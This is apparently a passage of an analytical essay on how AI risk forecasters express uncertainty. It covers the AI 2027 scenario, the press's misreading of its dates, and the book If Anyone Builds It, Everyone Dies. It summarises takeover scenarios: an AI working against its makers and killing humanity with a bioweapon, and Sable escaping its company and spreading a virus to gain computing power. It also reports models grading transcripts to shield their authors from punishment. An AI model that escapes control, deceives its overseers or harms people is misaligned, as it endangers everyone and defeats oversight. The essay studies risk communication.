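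People also react to whether a speaker attributes certainty to herself or to the world. According to *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024), people find the impersonal form more credible. The same could be true of doubt. Alquist, in *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, suggests that uncertainty is more embarrassing when the facts already exist and the speaker doesn't know them than when the outcome is not yet determined. Lohre (2020) likewise thought that people may find it more acceptable for a decision-maker to blame uncertainty on chance or outside causes than on a lack of knowledge.

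An AI forecaster will probably sound more credible saying "It depends on what governments decide in the next two years" than "I don't know". But much of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, for instance about how hard it is to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. A forecaster who presented all of it as chance would be misdescribing her forecast to protect her credibility.

### Scientists who hedge their own findings

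Another kind of uncertainty statement is a caveat about a study's limits, which concerns the quality of the evidence and usually includes no number. In *Simplifying Science*, Jensen (2007) gave each of 910 college students one of five news articles about cancer research. The articles varied in how much uncertainty they contained and in whether it was expressed by the scientists who did the research or by scientists who had not taken part. Students found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when the article contained more uncertainty and the scientists who did the research expressed it.

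Jensen published a journal article on the same question in 2008. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review for health officials, add that the hedging did not change how expert the students thought anyone was. One article was about lycopene, a substance that might help prevent prostate cancer. A researcher who admits the limits of her lycopene study may therefore seem more honest without seeming less able.

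The result for scientists did not fully replicate. When researchers tested four such articles on people recruited in shopping malls, hedging by the scientist responsible for the research made the journalist seem more credible, but not the scientist. Gretton and Mastroianni suggest that education may explain the difference, since college students may be more used to caveats, but nobody has established this.

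A very strong caveat can reduce trust. In a German study of long COVID, a scientist gave a figure for how common the condition was and added that "the study result of 13% is of limited significance". People trusted him less than when he left the caveat out, though their ratings of his competence, integrity and goodwill stayed the same. Perhaps they wondered why he mentioned the figure at all. AI forecasters take a similar risk when they publish a probability and then tell interviewers not to take it seriously.

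Single hedging words usually do little harm to trust. Gretton and Mastroianni cite several studies in which "might" or "could" did not affect trust, and one in which informal hedges such as "sort of" did, but only among people who scored lower on a test of scientific reasoning. Podcast guests hedge in everyday speech, so a remark such as "I'm kind of at 20 percent" may make the speaker sound less competent than the same number would in a report.

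Uncertainty tends to lower trust more when it comes from disagreement among experts. In one experiment, people who read conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less than people who read consistent ones. The effect was stronger when researchers or findings disagreed than when a single source changed its advice. A television debate between an AI researcher who expects catastrophe and one who dismisses the possibility could lower trust in both, or in the field, even if each would have seemed credible alone. A single researcher who described the range of expert opinion might lose less trust, but the experiment did not test that.

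### Why similar doubts get different reactions

A range around an unemployment figure looks like the product of a careful method. Most readers don't know how statisticians calculate it, but they can assume that somebody does, and that the range would be narrower if the government surveyed more households. In sport, everybody knows that the favourite sometimes loses, so an adviser who says the Cubs *will* win is claiming something nobody could know. An adviser who gives them a 57 percent chance seems to have done a calculation, but one who just says "I'm not sure" doesn't, and the listener may look for a more confident adviser.

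The experimenters also asked different questions. Van der Bles and colleagues asked about the people who had produced a number, whom participants never saw or heard. Gaertig and Simmons asked about an adviser while participants had money at stake. Kreps and Kriner measured trust in scientists in general. An audience could well believe one forecaster's range and still conclude that scientists as a group don't know much.

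The unemployment range and the odds on a baseball game express what van der Bles and colleagues, in their 2019 review, call direct uncertainty. Much of the doubt about extinction from AI is indirect, because people disagree about which arguments and analogies should count. Van der Bles and colleagues did not test how people react to indirect uncertainty, and in 2020 they called for research on it.

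### From official statistics to an AI catastrophe

Most of these experiments concern statistics or everyday forecasts, while warnings about AI concern a catastrophe that most forecasters consider unlikely and that nobody has a track record of predicting. *Paper Summary*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, concludes from the British experiments that it is fine to state numerical uncertainty to the public. It also notes that the experiments did not cover probabilities for beliefs, which are what most AI warnings give.

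Gaertig and Simmons tested probabilities, but their advisers named the likely winner and participants only had to back it. In one of their laboratory studies, people's preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the probability was higher. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction is asking for action against something she thinks probably won't happen. To follow her advice, her audience can't just back the likelier outcome, but must accept that the event is unlikely and still deserves a great deal of effort. Experiments with predictions about baseball games don't test whether people will trust someone who tells them this.

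A few experiments on hazards come closer, and they disagree.

- Nakayachi and colleagues, whose work Kerr and colleagues describe, gave people estimates of the chance of an earthquake. A statement that such assessments involve "high uncertainty" raised trust in seismologists, but only when the estimate was 20 percent, and not when it was 70 or 100.
- In a Canadian study that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, people read that there was disagreement about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water. They trusted the government marginally more when it presented the organism as a potential risk and recommended precautions.
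- In Spain, people read a message about an invented flu outbreak and its vaccine, supposedly from an official at the health ministry. They trusted the ministry less when the message admitted uncertainty, even if it added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of a health risk.

The earthquake result is the most encouraging for people who warn about AI, because it concerns a low probability of a serious disaster. But seismology is a recognised profession and people know that earthquakes happen, whereas AI researchers have to persuade some listeners that the danger exists at all. Some people who warn about AI also run companies that build it, so audiences may question their motives as well as their knowledge, and giving a range or percentage does not address doubts about motives.

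No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied how confident a person sounds when warning about AI and measured trust in that person, although one may exist outside the main preprint and medical databases. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* lists three similar experiments on AI systems, which varied how confident the system seemed, for example by having it begin with "I'm not sure, but…" or "The answer is…". They averaged only 151 participants.

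*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that gave each AI expert one of four texts at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. The texts differ in author, argument, subject and style, so the survey cannot show how a text's confidence alone affected the experts' reactions.

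*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk on AI risk and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if developers build advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. That is a large change for one event, but people who start at 50 percent are hardly typical of the public. Because the study followed only one audience at one event, it also can't show whether a more cautious or a more certain speaker would have moved them further.

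A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could film one speaker giving the same warning in several versions: that AI will kill everyone, that there is a 10 percent chance of it within a stated period, that the chance is between 2 and 30 percent, and that nobody knows but it could happen. Viewers would then rate the estimate and the speaker separately, as in the British experiments. In a further version, the speaker could give the 10 percent estimate and say that the evidence for it is thin. Honest forecasters most need results for this version, because many of them believe their own evidence is thin. The experiments so far give them reason to expect that stating a percentage will reduce trust only slightly, but provide almost no evidence about the effect of admitting that the estimate is poorly supported.

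## The AI 2027 scenario and the year in its title

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have published dated records of their estimates, so readers can compare those estimates with what the team wrote in *AI 2027*, what its members told interviewers and what newspapers printed.

### What the team wrote and what it believed

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* online on 3 April 2025. The scenario describes the next few years, much of it month by month. An invented American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that take over its programming and then its research, with each system helping to build a better one. By December 2027, the company has superintelligence. Along the way, researchers find signs that their best model is working against them, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing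 China, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and people survive.

Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft of the scenario in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision. Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he had volunteered part-time since October. He rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

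At publication, Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and every other author gave it at least 10 percent. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. None of the authors thought AGI would probably arrive by the end of the year in their title, but they did see 2027 as the most likely single year, or close to it.

AI 2027's authors were also unsure about its deadly ending. Lifland said he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 percent, and that many of the authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario.

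### Why the story is set in 2027

When work on the draft began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, but by then the team had a full draft. Lifland said that they could easily adjust the figures for computing power, but that moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team kept 2027, which was roughly their collective mode, or single most likely year.

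A story has to give each event a single date, so it can't show a distribution of possible dates. A writer also can't simply pick the most likely event for every month. Lifland gave the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A story built from the most likely outcome for each month would never include an extraordinary event, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52 percent. The team tried to avoid this problem while keeping each step plausible, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events.

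He wrote a story mainly because nobody else had described in detail how an AI takeover might happen, and because a concrete scenario feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. The detail also makes the whole scenario much less likely to come true. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to AIs having the particular goals they have in the story, and the scenario contains many other guesses like it.

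The title *AI 2027* continued a series that began with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He had meant to take that scenario to superintelligence, but when he reached 2027 he found the future so uncertain that he deleted the last chapter. *AI 2027* was the sequel, and when the team voted on its name, his first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like".

### Hedges in the text

The website calls the scenario "one of many possible futures" and describes the authors' task as impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war. A note before the 2027 chapters says the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. Lifland said the team wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

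In the PDF version of *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues admitted that "much of this is guesswork". Two sentences later they wrote that the team had "an excellent track record in forecasting" and that Kokotajlo's earlier scenario had "aged remarkably well". Both facts are useful to readers, but they may well remember only that the team was good at forecasting.

One hedge could have misled people about the date. The website says that over the course of 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. It adds that this is "roughly our median guess", but that it could happen up to about five times slower or faster. The authors seem to have meant the speed of the change, but someone reading quickly could easily conclude that 2027 was their median date for AGI. Their medians were later, as they said in a footnote.

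### Two launch interviews

On the day of the launch, Kokotajlo and Alexander spoke to Patel in the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. According to its description, the episode would go through every month "from now until the 2027 intelligence explosion", which made the date sound settled. On the podcast service Global Player, Patel used a slightly softer title but the same description.

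Alexander was much less sure in the interview itself. Within a couple of minutes he said that the median outcome for such a forecast was "being totally humiliated". He then praised Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as almost exactly right, and Kokotajlo told him he was overselling it, since it had got a bunch of things wrong too. Alexander said they named the new scenario after 2027 because that was when AI's help with AI research would start to produce results. Both men were candid that forecasts like theirs can be wrong, but neither gave a probability for 2027 in the first quarter of an hour, so a listener could not tell from that part how likely they thought that date was.

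Six weeks later, Kokotajlo was a guest on a New York Times podcast. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, introduced the forecast as suggesting that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us". The transcript also carries the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The next day's newsletter turned this into a question, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*

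Kokotajlo hedged better with Douthat than in the opening of Patel's episode. Before describing the scenario, he said that it was one best guess, that events could go faster or slower, and that he was now guessing "more like 2028 instead of 2027". But a minute after returning to the story, he said "we predict" that AI will automate software engineers' jobs in early 2027. Anyone who heard only that sentence would have thought his own forecast was 2027 rather than 2028.

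A forecaster explaining a story he helped to write will find it hard to avoid mixing his own forecast with the plot. He can easily leave out "in the scenario", and a listener may not notice the switch. Kokotajlo blurred the two again in a later Lawfare interview, where he described *AI 2027* as the team's best guess, at each moment, of the most likely continuation. That is a fair account of how they wrote it, but a sequence of events can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

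Retellings of AI 2027 varied in how much of it they kept. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a newspaper column from launch week, called it a "detailed fictional scenario". RealClearBooks' *What Will We Do With All That Free Time?* (2025) said it described how AI "could conquer humanity by the year 2027". This fits the racing ending, in which Lifland put the point of no return at the end of 2027, though the deaths come in 2030. The RealClearBooks summary omits the other ending and the authors' probabilities.

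Many people probably learned about the scenario through such versions. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and that video adaptations had millions of views.

### The dates move back

The AI Futures Project's record of Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI begins in 2018 at around 2070, a rough figure that the project inferred from a 30 percent estimate for 2040. His median fell to about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year, and 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved back slightly to 2028 in February 2025, and to the end of 2029 in August. In November 2025 he wrote on X that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though."

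On 22 November the team added a note to the top of the scenario, saying that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its median estimates were somewhat later. It released a new forecasting model at the end of the year, and in early January 2026 the press reported that the predicted destruction of humanity had been delayed. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc's was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", although nobody dies in 2027 even in the scenario's worse ending. The Daily Mirror claimed that an expert had revealed "exactly how long is left". eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) described Kokotajlo and his co-authors as "backpedaling".

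The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* had almost the same headline as the Guardian's article, but it reported that the new forecast did "not contain a guess for when AI may destroy humanity". The team had postponed its dates for AI that can code and do research by itself, and an editor had written the headline as if the delay applied to the destruction of humanity, the most frightening event in the story.

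### The three errors

The AI Futures Project replied with a list of three kinds of error and named the newspapers that had made each.

The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team was confident about 2027, but even Kokotajlo had thought AGI by the end of that year less likely than not. The Irish Examiner's version mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. eWeek tried to make the same correction but called 2027 "only a central estimate", which most readers would wrongly take to mean a median or an average.

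The team's second complaint was that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with a date from the new model. It said the Washington Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. The Irish Examiner compared 2027 with "the early 2030s" for AI that can code autonomously, and gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. The changes are much smaller when like is compared with like.

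| Estimate | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | about 40% | about 20% |

The January figures in the first and last rows are approximations Lifland gave in his AXRP interview. If "2028" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later but got the size of the change wrong.

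The website showed the dates the model produced when every input was set to its median value. These can differ a lot from the medians of the model's full range of results. Suppose one step towards AGI takes 2, 4 or 12 years, each equally likely, and the next takes 1, 2 or 10. The medians are 4 and 2, which add up to 6, but the median for the total is 12 years because at least one step will probably be slow. For the same reason, Lifland's medians for automated coding and AGI were three years apart, though his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The website displays one date for each milestone, so a journalist could hardly guess this from it.

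The third error was attributing Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo. The model's website opened with Lifland's inputs and said so in its top left corner, but the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror treated the results as Kokotajlo's. Lifland's median for AGI was about four years later than Kokotajlo's, so the error made Kokotajlo seem to have changed his mind more than he had. Lifland told AXRP that journalists probably assumed the inputs were Kokotajlo's because Kokotajlo is better known. The team later made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

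The Irish Examiner also quoted Kokotajlo's November post, but stopped just before "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The missing words contained his rough date and his hedge, and would have shown readers that he expected AGI at about the time the article gave for coding alone.

The team accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of mode and median "wrong, but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. This admission is fair, since a reporter who wanted to measure the change saw the year in the title and a date on a new website, and needed a footnote to learn that the first was a mode and the second a median. The last row of the table would have supported a simpler and accurate headline, such as "Forecaster halves his odds of AGI by 2027".

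### The dates move forward again

In April 2026 the team moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for what the team calls an Automated Coder went from 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, reported that the forecasts had moved slightly earlier again and that the team felt somewhat more confident in them.

These dates are back near the ones from the launch, but they are for different milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2025 the team forecast a "superhuman coder", which must do the work far faster and more cheaply than people can. Lifland's median for that was 2030. A year later he gave mid-2030 for the Automated Coder, which is easier to achieve, so his timeline was probably still a little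 longer than at the launch. In 2025 Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his date for AGI, and in 2026 he gave the same year for automated coding.

The team's dates for superintelligence are later than its dates for AGI. Under its definition, a superintelligent AI must be ahead of the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median human. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put his median for superintelligence at about 2036, a year or so after his median for AGI.

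No major newspaper seems to have covered the April or August change nearly as much as the January one. Kokotajlo's coding date moved about a year earlier and Lifland's moved by more, and these shifts were not much smaller than the delays that had made international news. Perhaps editors thought an expert becoming slightly more worried was a weak story, while a forecaster postponing a predicted catastrophe was a familiar and amusing one. Someone who follows AI only through the news would probably still think that the team's latest change was a delay.

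Even a specialist audience could get old forecasts. In an interview that AXRP published in August 2026, Lifland gave his medians from January, though he warned listeners that recent progress might have made his real timelines a bit shorter.

### Did the title spend credibility?

Some people who share the team's fears thought the title was a mistake from the start. They argued that it drew attention in 2025 but would damage the credibility of the team and of others who warn about AI in 2027. If that year ends without AGI, sceptics can use the title to discredit any later warning, including those that never mentioned 2027.

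This was always the likely result by the authors' own estimates, and even Kokotajlo put its chance at 60 percent. It wouldn't refute their probabilities, but most people will judge the scenario by its title, which doesn't include a percentage.

Critics also asked whether the authors had chosen a frighteningly close date for effect. Kokotajlo replied that he really thought the timeline was that short, and his recorded medians support this. One critic thought the public can't use a 10 percent chance of disaster and will treat it as either "it won't happen" or "it will". If so, a vivid story about 2027 moves people from wrongly dismissing the disaster to wrongly treating it as certain.

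In reply to the complaint about the title, the team said they would probably have chosen another name if the critics had objected before the launch. Kokotajlo now thinks that, of his three favourites, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. But very little of the scenario describes superintelligence, and the web address proposed for that title also contained "2027".

Others defended putting 2027 in the title, arguing that people who believe AGI may be very close should say so loudly, partly so that everyone can see if they were wrong. A later year might not have helped. If AI has obviously transformed the world by the end of 2027, few people will care that the title was early, and if AI looks like an ordinary technology then, "AI 2029" would have seemed just as foolish.

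Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team expected. He was glad that many had come to believe AGI could arrive soon, but some fixated on 2027 itself or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast. Overall, he thought the reception was mostly positive and far larger than he had expected.

The full harm from putting a year in the title can't be measured before 2028, but January 2026 gave an early indication. Newspapers were already reporting 2027 as a prediction that its author had withdrawn, almost two years before that year ended. A title without a year would have made that story harder to write, but it might also have attracted far fewer readers. There is no way to know how many of the million visitors came because of the date.

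### The model behind the story

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised the scenario on different grounds, arguing that the modelling gave it undeserved authority. Unlike many other stories about superintelligence, this one came with research appendices, graphs and computer code, and titotal suspected that it succeeded because it combined a gripping story with seemingly rigorous research. After going through the code for the timelines forecast, titotal concluded that the forecast's basic structure was highly questionable and that very little data supported it.

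The clearest example involves the length of the tasks that AI can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one of the model's two main versions, this length keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. The total time never exceeds 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), however many doublings there are, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in less than four years, whatever the starting length. When one Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median date moved later, to 2035.

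As titotal acknowledged, an equation that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, and the team's model switched to another method before the curve reached infinity. But the team had little evidence for this particular curve. It had also fixed the crucial 10 percent without allowing for uncertainty in that figure, even though the model was meant to express uncertainty. One of the team's arguments for accelerating growth supported the opposite conclusion, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

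Lifland told AXRP that titotal and an earlier critic, Peter Johnson, had found real problems, and that the team had changed the model as a result. But he rejected almost all of titotal's arguments against the value of such forecasts. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing the changes to the model among his reasons.

Titotal's point about authority is stronger than Lifland's reply allows, because Lifland also said in the same interview that the team made its timelines forecast late in the project and that it mainly served to explain their reasoning. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024, so anyone who thought a simulation had produced it was mistaken. Other parts of the research did shape the plot, such as the estimates of computing power and the spacing between milestones.

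Readers took the work on timelines as support for the title, though it had already led Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, to a later date before the launch. In February 2025 he moved his median from 2027 to 2028, giving as his main reason an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing for the forecast.

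## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a warning made without hedges

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. Its title expresses no doubt and the book gives no year, whereas *AI 2027* has a year in its title and puts its doubts in the notes. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and has argued for almost two decades that AI smarter than people would destroy them. Soares is MIRI's president. They chose to sound certain because they were nearly certain. "We do not mean that as hyperbole," they wrote, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes the line before rejecting it.

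### A conditional with no date

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare (Kraus, 2025), reports the book's full claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The warning is not about any existing system. It specifies an event and a condition, but gives no time window or probability.

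Someone can accept this claim without expecting superintelligence to be built in their lifetime. The political commentator Matthew Yglesias came close to that position in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He doubts that superintelligence is imminent but agrees that building it with current knowledge would be profoundly dangerous.

"We will all die soon" adds two claims to the book's conditional, that somebody will build the AI it warns about before governments prevent it, and that this will happen within a few years. A reader who is 98 percent sure of the conditional but sees a 30 percent chance that anyone will build such an AI in the next 20 years would put the risk over that period at only about 29 percent.

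Yudkowsky and Soares expect somebody to build superintelligence eventually unless governments stop it, so they want a worldwide ban. They don't claim to know that it will happen soon. In its description of the book, the publisher says humanity is on "the path to extinction" but still has time to change course.

Several critics treated the book's conditional warning as an unconditional prediction. Reason wrote that the authors think AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also put "inevitably" into the first premise of his summary, which thezvi reproduces in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, objected that the book presents doom as a foregone conclusion. But the authors propose a treaty to prevent doom, which they would have no reason to do if they thought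 it was inevitable.

Yudkowsky has blurred the distinction himself. Kraus recalls that he once told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. That statement has no "if", and its time window is the rest of Roose's life. Yudkowsky could believe it only if he was almost sure that someone would build superintelligence within decades. Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to control untrustworthy AI systems, found the same problem in the book. He was sympathetic to the claim about superintelligence built with today's techniques, but complained that the authors often state or imply the title's claim without limiting it to those techniques.

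The word "dies" also covers more than literal death. Soares has said he is happy to call it death if an AI turned people into something as different from us as dogs are from wolves, or kept only digital copies of them. He thought listing such exceptions would confuse a wide audience, and a title has no room for them. But readers who have just learned that the title isn't an exaggeration will probably take "dies" literally.

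### Certain of the ending, unsure of the plot

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the system's goals off those numbers. The book argues that training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things, much as a chess engine acts as if it wants to win. According to the book, what the system wants won't match what its makers intended, just as evolution favoured people who had children but produced people who use contraception. The book concludes that a superintelligence with odd goals would have little use for humans, could destroy them as a side effect of its projects, and would easily defeat them if they resisted.

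Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about each of these steps, but they say they can't predict what the AI would want. They illustrate this with Mink, an invented chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, which they call a toy example, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat. With one complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the humans. With further complications, it wants meaningless strings of text, or angry partners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real result to be stranger still.

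Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how an AI would defeat humanity. Three chapters describe one way this could happen, through the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its company and releases a virus that causes cancer, so that people give it ever more computing power to find cures. They think humanity is in the position of a beginner playing a chess engine, who can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move.

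Whether that justifies near-certainty depends on how the steps combine. Kraus lists three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether a hostile AI would succeed, and what happens before anyone builds one. If catastrophe requires a bad answer to all three, and the answers are independent, then someone who is 90 percent sure of each bad answer should put the probability of catastrophe at about 73 percent. To reach 98 percent, they would need to be more than 99 percent sure of each.

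Marcus made a similar objection to the Sable story, arguing that a string of improbable events is very unlikely to happen in full. thezvi replied that Sable tries many things at once and keeps backup plans, so a single failure wouldn't save anyone. The reply is right about this, since an AI with ten independent ways to take over, each with a 30 percent chance of working, would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding with at least one. But the reply addresses only Kraus's second question. It doesn't show that researchers will fail to give an AI safe goals, or that the world will still look like today's when they try.

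### Blunt or moderate

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He had once asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than groups with better graduates or more famous spokesmen, and it answered "moral clarity".

Alexander is one of the moderates. He describes them as people who think AI has a 5, 15 or 30 percent chance of turning on humanity, and who aren't sure what to do about it. They want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, and study the systems until the danger is clearer. MIRI thinks this is like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. Alexander found its leaders cagey about their own estimate of the chance, which he put at around 95 to 99 percent.

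Both sides say what they believe, and each also thinks its message is better public relations. The moderates expect a cautious tone to preserve their access to universities, companies and governments. MIRI expects the public to be tired of carefully tested phrases and ready to act if someone states the danger plainly.

Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, explains that the moderate message can sound odd because its proponents say AI might well end life on Earth and then ask companies to agree to voluntary audits. If engineers thought a plane had an even chance of crashing, they would ground it before running tests. Yudkowsky thinks a demand that matches the size of the danger would be more popular, but Piper says she has no idea who is right about public opinion.

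Raymond Arnold, who defended the book's title online, said that Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI had spent about eight years toning down their message because people told them they were bad at public relations. By his account, they came to feel that this had failed, since companies were racing to build the technology anyway.

Alexander would still have softened some of the book. It prominently calls for countries to enforce the ban with military strikes on illegal data centres if necessary. He would have said only that the ban would follow the usual rules of arms control, because hostile critics enjoy quoting the part about bombing.

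The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, described how bluntness might put off potential donors. In a comment under Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recalled talking to someone who took the danger seriously and was rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety. This person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that an earlier TIME article by Yudkowsky was largely responsible.

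The same discussion also shows how moderate wording can mislead. MacAskill had written that the risk of an AI takeover was "enormously important". Rob Bensinger, who sides with MIRI, thought this might be a polite way of referring to a chance of 1 in 10,000. MacAskill had elsewhere put the risk at 1 to 10 percent, at least a hundred times higher. If someone who follows the subject closely can misread him that badly, the public is likely to misread him too.

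These two anecdotes don't settle which strategy works better. The confidence heuristic suggests that MIRI's does, though people in the sports-betting experiments preferred a stated probability to a flat prediction. The two approaches may also help each other. Arnold compares them to Malcolm X and Martin Luther King, since a moderate demand sounds more reasonable beside a radical one. But opponents could equally treat every moderate as a radical, as MacAskill's rich acquaintance did.

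### The interviews

Alexander also considered the view that a modern book is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz". On that view the interviews matter more than the chapters, because they reach far more people.

Ezra Klein interviewed Yudkowsky on his New York Times podcast. One listener, who counted Klein among the mainstream commentators most sympathetic to fears about AI, thought Klein had done his best to let Yudkowsky make the case. But the conversation was short, and many answers relied on ideas that a newcomer wouldn't have met. In some of the most popular comments on the episode, people complained that Yudkowsky was not the best communicator. Another listener doubted that his comparison with evolution convinces as many people as he seems to think. His reasons take a book to explain, so even an interview with a friendly host can easily leave an audience knowing that he is certain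 but not why.

Roose profiled Yudkowsky for the same newspaper, which called him "AI's prophet of doom". In a profile, a journalist can report how certain Yudkowsky is without judging whether he is right, and thezvi thought Roose had done so fairly. The newspaper's technology podcast, *Hard Fork*, also covered the book.

Soares appeared on Spencer Greenberg's podcast in October. The episode notes for Greenberg (2025), *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, present the book's assertions as questions, starting with the title. Others include whether the danger really differs from that of nuclear weapons or pandemics, and whether anyone can predict the behaviour of something "grown" rather than "crafted". The last question is difficult for Soares because, if nobody can predict what such a system will do, he needs to explain how he can be so sure that it will kill everyone. He answers that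 very few of the things it might want would leave humans alive, so he doesn't need to know which of them it will want.

### What the reviewers objected to

Few reviewers rejected the whole idea of danger, but Reason's did, calling the argument a "daisy chain of thought experiments" and the proposed ban an attempt to outlaw promising technology. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected more narrowly that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When the critic reposted the review, he added evidence against his own objection. Anthropic, an AI company, had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3 percent of the time when told that a good grade would. He took this as a sign that AI systems might be starting to want things.

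A larger group accepted that the danger was real but thought the book was too confident. Kraus called that confidence premature, but added that it was also too early for sceptics to declare victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Piper agreed with about half of the book and thought it "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states". She identified two premises that the book relies on but barely defends: that nobody can build a superintelligence that just answers questions and has no long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs is pointless. She was unsure before reading the book whether people could safely shape an AI's wants, and remained unsure afterwards.

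In his Guardian article *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) noted that history is full of both failed predictions of catastrophe and ignored warnings, and that Yudkowsky himself once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he added that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger "and still be right". A poor record is a good reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, but it doesn't show that any particular step in his reasoning is wrong.

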